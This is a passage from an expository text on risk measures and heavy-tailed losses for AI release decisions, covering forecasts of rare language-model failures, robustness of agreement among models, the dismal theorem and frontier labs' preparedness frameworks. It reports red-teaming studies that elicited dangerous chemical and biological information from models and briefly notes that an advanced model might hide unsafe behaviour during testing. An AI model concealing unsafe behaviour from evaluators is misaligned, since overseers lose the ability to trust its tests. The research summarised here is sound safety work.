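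ES also has a weakness when the plausible models include losses with an infinite mean. Suppose one case in 10,000 brings a Pareto loss with an index of 1. VaR at 95% hardly changes, but ES becomes infinite. Embrechts and colleagues warn that minimising ES from historical data may be as problematic as minimising VaR unless the analyst can rule out such models. The ten disaster records do not rule them out, because the interval for the index extends below 1.

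A developer choosing among three fixed options cannot reshape its losses as freely as this firm, but it can choose safeguards. A target for VaR at 99% would give it no reason to make disasters less severe once their probability is below 1%.

### Forecasting a language model's worst prompts

A language model's test records are often simply passes and failures, so a test without failures leaves no large losses to which an analyst could fit a tail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get around this by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. A model may refuse a harmful request almost every time but comply once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, $p$, and convert it to a score

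$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. This is an exponential tail, the generalised Pareto case with $\xi=0$. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If $p_n$ is the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the line implies

$$-\ln p_n=C\,n^{-B}$$

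for constants $C$ and $B$, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln p_n$ by the same factor. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a $p$ of at least $e^{-10}$, about 0.005%, and one in 1,000 has a $p$ of at least $e^{-8}$, about 0.03%. The factor is then 0.8. The forecast is 0.6% for one prompt in 100,000 and 12% for one in a billion.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, an approach they call the log-normal method.

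| Result for the highest elicitation probability | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line performed better because the behaviour of typical prompts is a poor guide to the most dangerous ones. Even so, its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. In absolute terms, the average errors were below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny. Using 1,000 prompts instead of 100 reduced the line's average error by about 0.7 powers of ten but barely improved the log-normal method.

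For a release decision, the chance of at least one failure across all prompts may matter more than the single worst prompt. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to forecast this total risk with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

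They also used the forecasts to decide whether a tester with a fixed budget should generate more attacks with a cheap model or fewer with a more expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the two options actually differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. Forecasts this rough are therefore useful mainly when the options are far apart.

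The experiments covered deployments at most three powers of ten larger than the test, with prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extending the line over six powers of ten. If the factor of 0.8 in the example could be anywhere between 0.75 and 0.85, the forecast for one prompt in a billion would range from about 5% to 24%. Attackers also change their methods once a system is public, which makes the test prompts less representative. The forecast concerns the probability of a failure, so the developer cannot use it to estimate how much harm the failure would do or the tail index of the losses.

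### Why the forecasts miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, break down the error of this method. Let $M$ be the number of test prompts. Apart from a small remainder, they show that

$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual highest score}=T+C-G.$$

The term $T$ is noise from the ranks of the test scores. The method assumes that a share $1/(M+1)$ of prompts would exceed the highest of $M$ scores, but on the logarithmic scale that the line uses, the highest score is on average rarer than that. With ten scores, this makes the forecast too high on average. The term $C$ comes from curvature, which makes the forecast too low if the true scores rise faster than a straight line and too high if they level off. The term $G$ is positive when deployment includes a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that the test happened to miss, and it always lowers the forecast. The remainder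 is small only for some tails. For Pareto tails and for scores with an upper limit, it is about as large as the noise, however many test prompts there are.

They then applied the forecast to real user prompts labelled toxic in a public collection of conversations. The risk was the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and fitted each line to a sample of 44 prompts. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment size. At the size where each model's forecast did worst, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

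Jones and colleagues found that only about a third of their forecasts were too low, but the two results are hard to compare because Schwarzer and Niekum used fewer test prompts, real users wrote them, and the factors of 5 to 246 are for the least favourable size for each model. Schwarzer and Niekum's results for other scores were also less one-sided. With 5,000 test prompts, the forecast was too high on average for four of five scores, including the length of a reply and its rated toxicity. They suggest that some of these scores have an upper limit, which the straight line overshoots. For the offensive-word score, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000, so a developer cannot correct the forecast by adding the same safety margin every time.

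### Training a model so that its tail is easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum also changed the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly divided training prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, measured how badly a line fitted to the test set predicted the highest scores in the deployment, and trained the model to reduce this error. A model can reduce the error by becoming more dangerous in a predictable way. In one run without protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks changes that would make an individual prompt riskier.

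The experiments used a language model that had to keep a password secret and an agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. In both settings, most test sets lacked a rare, dangerous kind of task that the deployment set contained.

| Setting | Reduction in squared forecast error | Reduction from ordinary training against the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Password game | about 60-fold | less than 6-fold |
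| Grid with traps | 14-fold | 15-fold |

In the grid, ordinary training did as well as the researchers' method until they also corrected each forecast using the training tasks. The reductions were then 52-fold for their method and 26-fold for ordinary training. In the password game, the trained model was also much less likely to reveal the password.

Results on the toxic prompts were more mixed. The first runs greatly reduced the forecast error but ruined the models, which answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. The researchers do not count these runs as evidence for their method. A gentler version kept the model almost unchanged and reduced the squared error 3.2-fold. Schwarzer and Niekum have tested models of at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the largest systems.

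In a release decision, the retrained model is a new option with its own payoffs. Its tail may be easier to estimate, but the developer still has to check that the model remains useful and that retraining has not shifted its failures to behavior the score does not measure.

### Varying the measure and the tail together

An option can pass one test that varies only the risk measure and another that varies only the distribution, but still do badly when a cautious measure is applied to a heavy-tailed distribution. The developer should therefore compute every measure under every plausible tail and report the results in a table.

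The tail models being compared should differ only where the evidence is weak. In *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*, Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024) separate losses whose distribution the analyst knows well from those whose distribution is uncertain. They require law invariance only for the first kind, because two losses with the same distribution under an estimated model may be known with very different confidence. In the release example, the developer has hundreds of records of good outcomes but only ten of disasters, so it can fix the ordinary payoffs and the chance of disaster and vary the tail index of the disaster losses.

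The table below does this, with disaster losses starting at 500 for full release and 150 for staged release. Each cell gives the best option, then how far staged release falls short of it.

| Measure | Index 3 | Index 2 | Index 1.5 | Index 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Full, 31.3 | Full, 29.2 | Full, 25.0 | Staged, 0 |
| VaR at 95% | Full, 10 | Full, 10 | Full, 10 | Full, 10 |
| ES at 80% | Staged, 0 | Staged, 0 | Staged, 0 | Staged, 0 |
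| ES at 90% | Staged, 0 | Staged, 0 | Staged, 0 | Withholding, 51.5 |
| ES at 95% | Withholding, 4.5 | Withholding, 12 | Withholding, 27 | Withholding, 147 |

No option is best in every cell. Suppose the developer accepts any option that is never more than 35 worse than the best. If the index is between 1.5 and 3, only staged release meets this standard, with a largest shortfall of 31.3. Full release falls short of the best option by as much as 276, and withholding by as much as 87.3. If the index could be 1.1, no option meets the standard under all five measures, but staged release still meets it if the developer can rule out attitudes more cautious than ES at 80%.

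These figures assume the same index for both kinds of release. With an index of 3 for full release and 1.5 for staged release, full release is slightly ahead under ES at 80%, by 36.5 to 34.3. The largest shortfall of staged release rises only to 32.5, so staged release still survives when the two indices vary separately between 1.5 and 3.

Shen and colleagues also describe a common shortcut, the worst-case ES, which is the highest ES over a set of plausible models. For indices between 1.5 and 3, the resulting payoff at the 95% level is −276 for full release and −27 for staged release. Both figures come from the lowest index, so the shortcut does not show how the options compare under the other tails, and whoever sets the lower limit decides the result. *Robust quasi-convex risk measures and applications* (Centrone, Hitaj and colleagues, 2026) extends worst-case scoring to measures that are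 not cash-invariant, which would let the developer treat expected utility in the same way.

The set of models must be chosen with some care. One set that Centrone and colleagues consider contains every payoff that differs from the estimated one by at most a fixed amount in each case. Under a monotone, cash-invariant measure, using this set raises the risk of every uncertain option by that amount, so it cannot change the ranking of full and staged release. Other sets contain every distribution within a small statistical distance of the estimate. Schwarzer and Niekum show that, for large enough $N$, two distributions can be arbitrarily close in two common distances, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the 1-Wasserstein distance, while the scores that one case in $N$ exceeds are arbitrarily far apart. A component with a probability of $2/N$ hardly affects either distance, yet it determines the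 worst case among $N$.

It works better to assume that no extreme score is more than $\rho$ times as common in deployment as the model implies. The developer can then replace a forecast for $n$ prompts with one for $\rho n$. This is still an assumption about the tail, but people can more easily discuss whether a factor of 10 is too small than whether a divergence of 0.01 is.

The table also shows that staged release stays within 35 of the best option under all five measures as long as the common index is above about 1.4. If the estimate of the index stays near 2, the developer needs about 36 disaster records to raise the lower end of the 95% interval to about 1.4. At a disaster rate of 1%, this means about 3,600 test records, which is realistic only if the disasters happen in simulations or controlled tests.

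## Losses that no fitted distribution contains

Changing the tail index changes how large a known kind of disaster can be, but it does not add kinds that nobody has recorded or imagined. If the fitted distribution gives such an event no probability, or far too little, even the most cautious risk measure cannot account for it. These omissions weaken the most common reason for trusting a decision that many measures agree on.

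### Why agreement seems to support a decision

Suppose five risk measures all rank full release first, and the developer concludes that full release is the right choice. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. Each of the five measures is a reasonable way to rank the options.
2. All five rank full release first.
3. If full release were the wrong choice, at least one of the five would probably rank another option first.
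4. Full release is therefore probably the right choice.

The developer can defend the first premise by appeal to the axioms and check the second by calculation. The third would be plausible if the measures' errors were independent. If each measure then had a 20% chance of ranking a wrong option first, all five would do so together only about three times in 10,000.

The developer calculates every law-invariant measure from the same distribution. If there is a 10% chance that this distribution leaves out a loss large enough to change the right decision, there is about a 10% chance that all five measures lead to the wrong decision, and adding a sixth does not reduce that chance.

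Agreement among risk measures supports a weaker conclusion even if the measures are not independent. If the fitted distribution is correct and the right attitude to risk is among those tested, the developer does not have to decide which attitude is right. But the agreement is not evidence about how likely or how large a disaster is.

Giving up law invariance doesn't solve the problem, because a measure that gives extra weight to losses in a recession still needs a list of events to weight. ES at 95% can multiply an event's probability by up to 20, but an event with probability zero stays at zero. Even the most conservative measure, the largest possible loss, is only 1000 for full release, because the table contains nothing worse.

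### An event missing from the table

Suppose full release also carries a one-in-100,000 chance of losing 3 million, and the good outcome becomes less likely by the same amount. The table compares five measures that all ranked full release first before this change. Each figure is a payoff.

| Measure | Full release, original | Full release, with the event | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 84.8 | 54.8 | 55.6 |
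| VaR at 95% | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| ES at 50% | 69.6 | 9.6 | 51.2 |
| ES at 70% | 49.3 | −50.7 | 45.3 |
| Entropic, $\gamma=0.001$ | 75.9 | about −2,990,000 | 55.2 |

All five risk measures ranked full release first before the event was added. Four of them now rank staged release first, with no change in attitudes to risk. The event lowers the mean of full release by 30, to just below that of staged release. Staged release now second-order dominates full release, so every law-invariant convex measure ranks staged release at least as high. VaR at 95% still ranks full release first because the event lies far beyond its threshold.

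Tests would probably not warn the developer. The chance that the event never occurs in 10,000 independent trials of full release is $(1-10^{-5})^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, and an isolated test environment may be unable to produce the event at all. Fitting a tail to the ten recorded disasters would not help much either if the event has a different cause. With a tail index of 2, the fitted tail gives a loss above 3 million a probability of about one in 3.6 billion, which is 36,000 times too small.

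### When agreement among models counts as evidence

Scientists often use several models they know to be inaccurate, and philosophers have long debated what it means when those models agree. In *Robustness analysis*, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) trace the debate to the ecologist Richard Levins. He suggested in the 1960s that if models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification. William Wimsatt added in 1981 that the models must be at least partly independent. He used the term "illusory robustness" for cases where people wrongly assume this independence.

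Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that competing models of the same thing always share some assumptions, so their agreement may come from those assumptions. Houkes and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model of neighbourhood segregation in which residents consider neighbours up to a certain distance away. A result that holds at every distance is informative about real cities only if one of the tested versions is correct. Likewise, a decision that holds under every risk measure is informative about the actual release only if the distribution is accurate enough.

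Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defend a more limited use of agreement. If a result survives when researchers replace a doubtful assumption, they can rule out that assumption as its source. This should make them more confident in the result, provided they have evidence for the assumptions they keep. Jonah Schupbach similarly treats each variation as a way to eliminate a rival explanation. By changing the risk measure, the developer can rule out that full release wins only because the options were ranked by the mean. To test whether it wins only because the table contains no larger disaster, the developer has to change the table.

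Houkes and colleagues distinguish changes to a model's parameters, its structure and the whole framework. In the release example, the developer could change the tail index, add a new event, or replace the fitted distribution with an analysis of how faults spread between connected systems. Results that hold across different frameworks have the best claim to independence, but they are hard to find.

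They also point out that failed tests can be valuable. One group of researchers rebuilt a model of how scientists share information, using another framework, and could not reproduce the earlier results. The failure helped them find the assumptions responsible. A developer can learn from disagreement between risk measures in the same way. Once the event is in the table, VaR leads to a different decision from the other four measures, and the developer learns that the decision depends on losses beyond the 95% threshold.

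### What trials can show about a mean

No statistical test can solve the problem without an assumption about the tail, as Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. They considered any class of distributions with finite means in which every value of the mean occurs and every mixture of two members is also a member. Suppose a test of whether the mean equals a given value rejects that value at most 5% of the time when it is correct, whichever distribution in the class produced the data. The test then also rejects the value at most 5% of the time when the value is wrong, so it detects a wrong value no more often than a test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time.

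The proof relies on adding a loss so rare that the sample is unlikely to contain it. If the original full release, which has a mean of 84.8, is given an additional one-in-a-million chance of losing 84.8 million, its mean falls to zero. A sample of 10,000 trials has a 99% chance of containing no such loss, and it is then indistinguishable from a sample of the original release. A test that finds a positive mean in 95% of samples from the original must therefore also find one in at least 94% of samples from the new distribution, whose mean is not positive. For any sample size, the loss can be made so rare and so large that the two rates are practically equal.

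*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) shows that for quantities that are never negative, such as losses measured from zero, no finite sample gives a useful upper limit on the average without further restrictions on the distribution. A useful lower limit is still possible, because counting every loss above 1000 as 1000 can only reduce the average. Trials alone can therefore show that the average loss is too high, but concluding that it is low enough requires such restrictions.

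The theorem does not apply to VaR, since the share of results below a threshold reveals a quantile whatever the tail looks like.

If losses above 1000 have a known cap, $B$, their contribution to the expected loss can be bounded. If none of 10,000 trials has a loss above 1000, the chance of such a loss is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence, so these losses add at most $0.0003B$ to the expected loss. If we treat the rest of both distributions as known, full release, which leads staged release by 29.2, is sure to stay ahead only if $B$ is below about 97,000. If the cap is 3 million, the developer needs about 308,000 trials without such a loss to reach the same conclusion.

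Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reaches a similar conclusion about general-purpose AI. The possible inputs are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can establish the overall probability of failure. An advanced model might also hide unsafe behaviour during testing. Navaie uses aviation's design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours only as an analogy, because AI lacks comparable failure records and stable operating conditions. Even for aircraft, showing from trials alone that the target is met, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion flight-hours without a catastrophic failure.

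### The dismal theorem

Climate economists argued at length about the same difficulty. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much consumption people should give up now to guarantee one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. The answer depends on expected marginal utility, because an extra unit is worth most when people have very little.

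Set today's consumption to 1, let $C$ be future consumption, and write $Z=-\ln C$ for the fall in its logarithm. With constant relative risk aversion $\eta$, marginal utility is $C^{-\eta}=e^{\eta Z}$. If $Z$ is normal with a known mean $m$ and a known standard deviation $s$, its expected value is finite:

$$E[e^{\eta Z}]=e^{\eta m+\eta^2s^2/2}.$$

In practice, people have to estimate $s$ from past observations or scientific studies. They should therefore average the normal distribution over all the values of $s$ that remain plausible after $n$ observations. Under Weitzman's assumptions, this gives a Student t distribution, which has a density that falls only like $z^{-(n+k)}$ for large $z$, where $k$ represents the strength of prior knowledge. Expected marginal utility then contains the integral

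$$\int^\infty e^{\eta z}z^{-(n+k)}\,dz=\infty.$$

The exponential eventually outgrows any power of $z$, so the result holds for every positive $\eta$ and any finite amount of data. The result also doesn't require the initial distribution to be normal. Losses can be bounded for each known value of $s$, and uncertainty about $s$ alone is enough to produce the heavy tail.

To obtain a finite figure, Weitzman assumes that consumption cannot fall below a small amount $D$. He links $D$ to how much consumption society would give up to reduce the chance of its own destruction, much as people pay to reduce their own risk of death. With $\eta=2$, $D$ is about 1% of today's consumption if society values its survival at 100 times annual consumption, and about 0.1% if the value is 1,000 times. By the dismal theorem, the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as the value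 placed on survival rises, for any $n$ and $k$. Weitzman calls this a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle" for situations where losses could be unlimited.

The mathematics is correct, but some of the outcomes that make the integral infinite could not occur in any economy. The integrand starts to rise at $z=(n+k)/\eta$. With $\eta=2$ and $n+k=10$, consumption at that point is 0.7% of today's. With $n+k=100$, it is less than one part in $10^{21}$ of today's, and the whole world would consume far less than a cent's worth of goods.

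### Replies to the theorem

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simpler model in which a heavy tail alone is not enough. Suppose that in a catastrophe, consumption falls below a share $c$ of today's with probability $c^\alpha$, so that $1/C$ has a Pareto tail with index $\alpha$. Expected marginal utility is

$$\int_0^1 c^{-\eta}\,\alpha c^{\alpha-1}\,dc,$$

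which is finite only if $\alpha>\eta$. Expected utility itself is finite if $\alpha+1>\eta$. The result therefore depends on both the tail and the utility function.

Nordhaus criticises the use of a utility function that falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Under such a function, society should spend 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid that would destroy all consumption, however small the chance of a collision. He thinks it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

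Nordhaus also questions whether climate risks have the required tail. Weitzman assumed a 1% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 20°C of warming, but Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue for a limit of about 12°C. Weitzman, who had already considered such a limit, replied that the damage from extreme warming would still be so uncertain that losses were unbounded for practical purposes.

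Nordhaus looked for evidence on losses themselves in data on output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than 50% over a decade made up 1.1% of his observations. The estimated Pareto parameter was 4.2 for all falls above 15%, but 2.4 for those above 70%. Using a value of 3, he concluded that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if relative risk aversion were at least 4.

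This evidence is weaker than it looks. His formula uses the exponent of the density of consumption, which is one less than the tail index. If his estimates are tail indices, which the usual estimators produce, an index of 3 requires a risk aversion of only 3. The figure for the worst falls would require about 2.4, not far above Weitzman's 2. The data also contain no worldwide collapse, just as a developer's trials may contain no disaster.

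The outcome of a release decision can have an infinite expected loss without affecting which policy is best. For example, if an asteroid will strike with the same probability whatever we do, it gives us no reason to prefer one policy to another. A developer should therefore ask how much each option changes the chance of a catastrophe. In the release example, full release stops having the better mean outcome only if it raises the chance of losing 3 million by at least 9.7 in a million compared with staged release.

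In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck argues that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense and that any bound on it makes its expected value finite. He adds that with such a bound, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one.

The economist Antony Millner reviewed the dispute in 2013 and divided the criticisms into three groups: that the theorem has no implications for policy, that the tails are not heavy enough, and that the utility function is unsuitable. He thought the first two could be resolved by extending the model. He considered the third sound, but it left open how to measure welfare when a catastrophe is possible.

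### What a cap changes

The table shows how much expected marginal utility in a catastrophe, relative to today's, depends on the cap. The calculation uses $\eta=2$ and treats every outcome below the limit as equal to the limit.

| Lowest consumption, as a share of today's | Tail index 3 | Tail index 1.5 | Tail index 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.98 | 37 | 199 |
| 0.1% | 3.00 | 123 | 1,999 |
| 0.01% | 3.00 | 397 | 19,999 |

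The limit hardly matters with an index of 3, because the integral converges without it, but with an index of 1, lowering the limit tenfold raises the answer about tenfold. Nordhaus uses the term "strong tail dominance" for cases where the answer never converges, and "weak tail dominance" for cases where it converges but extreme events greatly affect it.

The same model illustrates Pindyck's comparison. Suppose a heavy-tailed catastrophe has a tail index of 1.5, and a thin-tailed one is certain to leave consumption at 30% of today's level, which gives a marginal utility of 11.1. If consumption cannot fall below 10% of today's level, the heavy-tailed catastrophe has an expected marginal utility of 9.6, so the thin-tailed one justifies more spending. If the limit is 1%, the expected marginal utility of the heavy-tailed catastrophe rises to 37, and it justifies more spending than the thin-tailed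 one.

One can also choose a utility function that limits marginal utility without an abrupt cap. Masako Ikefuji, Roger Laeven, Jan Magnus and Chris Muris studied which functions are compatible with heavy tails. One of them, Pareto utility, is

$$u(c)=1-\left(1+\frac{c}{b}\right)^{-a},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive. Its relative risk aversion is $(a+1)c/(b+c)$, which falls to zero as consumption does, so the condition behind the dismal theorem no longer holds. But with $a=1$, marginal utility at zero consumption is 121 times today's if $b=0.1$ and about 10,200 times today's if $b=0.01$. Someone still has to choose $b$, and few observations bear on that choice.

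Weitzman had expected this outcome. He wrote in 2009 that the infinity is easy to remove, but that the finite answer then depends on limits nobody understands well. Responding to his critics, Weitzman (2011) said that he cared much more about the basic ideas than about the technicalities. The critics are more convincing about the infinity, and a developer does not need to assume that losses are unlimited. But a large finite loss can still determine the decision, as the omitted event did, so the developer has to justify whatever cap it puts on losses.

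### Errors in the argument for safety

A safety analysis may say that a loss of 3 million is impossible or almost impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. The overall probability is

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)P(A)+P(X\mid\text{not }A)P(\text{not }A).$$

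Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is about one in a million.

A fitted distribution can omit a possible loss because the analysis behind it is flawed. Suppose a developer's analysis rules out a loss of 3 million, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the loss has a 1% probability when the analysis is flawed, its overall probability is one in 100,000.

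A failure rate of one in a thousand may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Flaws can lie in the theory, the model that applies it or the calculations. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

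They also examined the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. One analysis put the risk of producing dangerous "strange matter" below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. After the accelerator had run for five years, two researchers noticed that the analysis used Earth's survival so far as evidence, even though nobody could have observed any other outcome. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

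A physicist discussing the risk of a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that an error in the reasoning is far more likely than that, so the number gives little reassurance.

When the estimated risk is moderate, an error in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall only slightly and could rise a great deal. A harder problem is that nobody knows the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the most difficult number to estimate, and a developer could choose it to support either decision.

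Their remedy restores the independence that the five risk measures lacked. A later safety study for the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments, each of which applies if the ones before it fail. First, any black holes the collider produced should evaporate quickly. If they do not, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones on Earth. If both arguments are wrong, black holes able to consume Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still observe.

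Suppose the developer obtains a second safety argument, independent of the first, that also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million, so the probability of losing 3 million falls from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million. The mean of full release returns almost to 84.8. Adding another risk measure would not have changed that probability. Two arguments from the same team, using the same data, would give much less protection.

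### Giving rare catastrophes a fixed weight

In 2000, the mathematician and economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed axioms for decisions with catastrophic risks. She objected that expected utility with a bounded utility function is insensitive to rare events. If two options differ in expected utility, changing their outcomes in a sufficiently improbable event cannot reverse their ranking. In the release example, full release leads by 29.2. If payoffs must lie between −3 million and 100, changing them in an event with a probability below about 4.9 in a million under each option cannot overturn that lead.

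Her axioms require a ranking to respond to both rare and frequent events and to be continuous and linear in the utilities of outcomes. Every rule that satisfies them is a sum, with positive weights, of expected utility and a second term that depends only on events of arbitrarily small probability.

A table with a few outcomes contains no events of arbitrarily small probability, so a developer would need a substitute for the second term, such as the payoff in a named catastrophe. Suppose only full release could cause a loss of 3 million, and this catastrophe receives a fixed weight $w$. Full release ranks below staged release once $w$ exceeds about one in 100,000. The rule gives the same ranking as adding $w$ to the probability of the catastrophe, except that $w$ stays the same even if new evidence makes the catastrophe seem less likely.

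The axioms support paying attention to rare catastrophes but do not determine $w$. The developer must also think of the catastrophe and estimate its payoff, so the rule offers no protection against an event nobody has imagined.

### What each remedy assumes

If a developer can put an upper limit of $q$ on the probability of an omitted loss and $B$ on its size, the loss lowers the mean by at most about $qB$. Assuming staged release carries no such risk, full release keeps its lead if $qB$ is below 29.2. Both limits need support from outside the fitted distribution, such as a safety argument for $q$ and a physical limit on the damage for $B$.

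With stress scenarios, the developer doesn't need to choose a probability at the start. The developer names an event, estimates its loss and calculates how likely the event would have to be to change the decision. When the risk measure is the mean, an event that only full release can cause has a break-even probability of about one in 1,000 if the loss is 30,000, and about one in 103,000 if the loss is 3 million. People can then discuss whether the actual probability is likely to be higher. This method still misses any event the developer doesn't name.

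Insurers face the same problem with AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that the technology changes too quickly for models based on past claims. They recommend catastrophe scenarios that include the failure of a supplier on which many firms depend, since three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. One defect could therefore cause losses at many firms at once, and a sample of separate incidents might not reveal that risk. They also recommend that insurers exclude widespread losses they cannot yet insure, but someone else must then bear those losses. For the largest risks, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer for AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government support.

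A hard constraint rules out every option beyond a limit, even one that is only just beyond it and has enormous benefits. For example, a developer might reject any release with more than a one-in-a-million chance of losing over 1 million. This rule is a limit on VaR at 99.9999%, so it depends on the same distribution as the other measures. Full release would pass under the original table, where the probability of such a loss is zero, but would fail if the omitted event were included. Release thresholds often constrain something the developer can observe instead, such as the number of users or the system's capabilities. Such a constraint depends less on a fitted tail, but it assumes that the observed feature is closely related to the danger.

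Precaution goes further and favours withholding any release that might cause a catastrophe. Critics object that this would prohibit almost everything, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection to acting on tiny probabilities and replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

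Neither reply shows that withholding is safe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* itself notes that doing nothing is sometimes just one option among others. A competitor's release might cause harm, and society might lack a defence that the withheld system would have provided. Because these possibilities have plausible causes, the developer cannot assume, as it can with the pencil, that they cancel the risks of release.

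Suppose the chance of losing 3 million is three in 100,000 under full release and one in 100,000 under staged release. Under withholding, the chance is two in 100,000, because a less careful competitor would act in the developer's place. The other payoffs stay as in the original table.

| Option | Mean payoff | Average payoff in the worst 5% | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | −5.2 | −1,976 | −3,000,000 |
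| Staged release | 25.6 | −612 | −3,000,000 |
| Withholding | −60 | −1,200 | −3,000,000 |

ES at 95% ranked withholding first in the original example, but now ranks staged release first. The worst payoff no longer distinguishes between the options. If the loss had an infinite expected value under all three, the mean and ES could not rank them either, and the developer would have to compare the options' chances of catastrophe directly.

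## Using the test in an AI release decision

Companies that build the most advanced AI check whether a model has reached a stated level of capability, add safeguards if it has, and then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough. They do not choose between releases by comparing risk measures, but a test of risk measures could help them judge the remaining risk. That judgement is based on few published numbers.

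### How developers decide in 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High and Critical levels of capability for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the safeguards and the remaining risk of severe harm, and assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation.

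A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, not on the losses a release might cause, so it is not a risk measure. It cannot rank full release, staged release and withholding, because all three involve the same model. That ranking depends on the group's judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance.

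Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold also takes judgement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that evaluations and expert assessments could not rule out Critical capabilities in its Astra model. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as Critical, the company's first model at that level. By then OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

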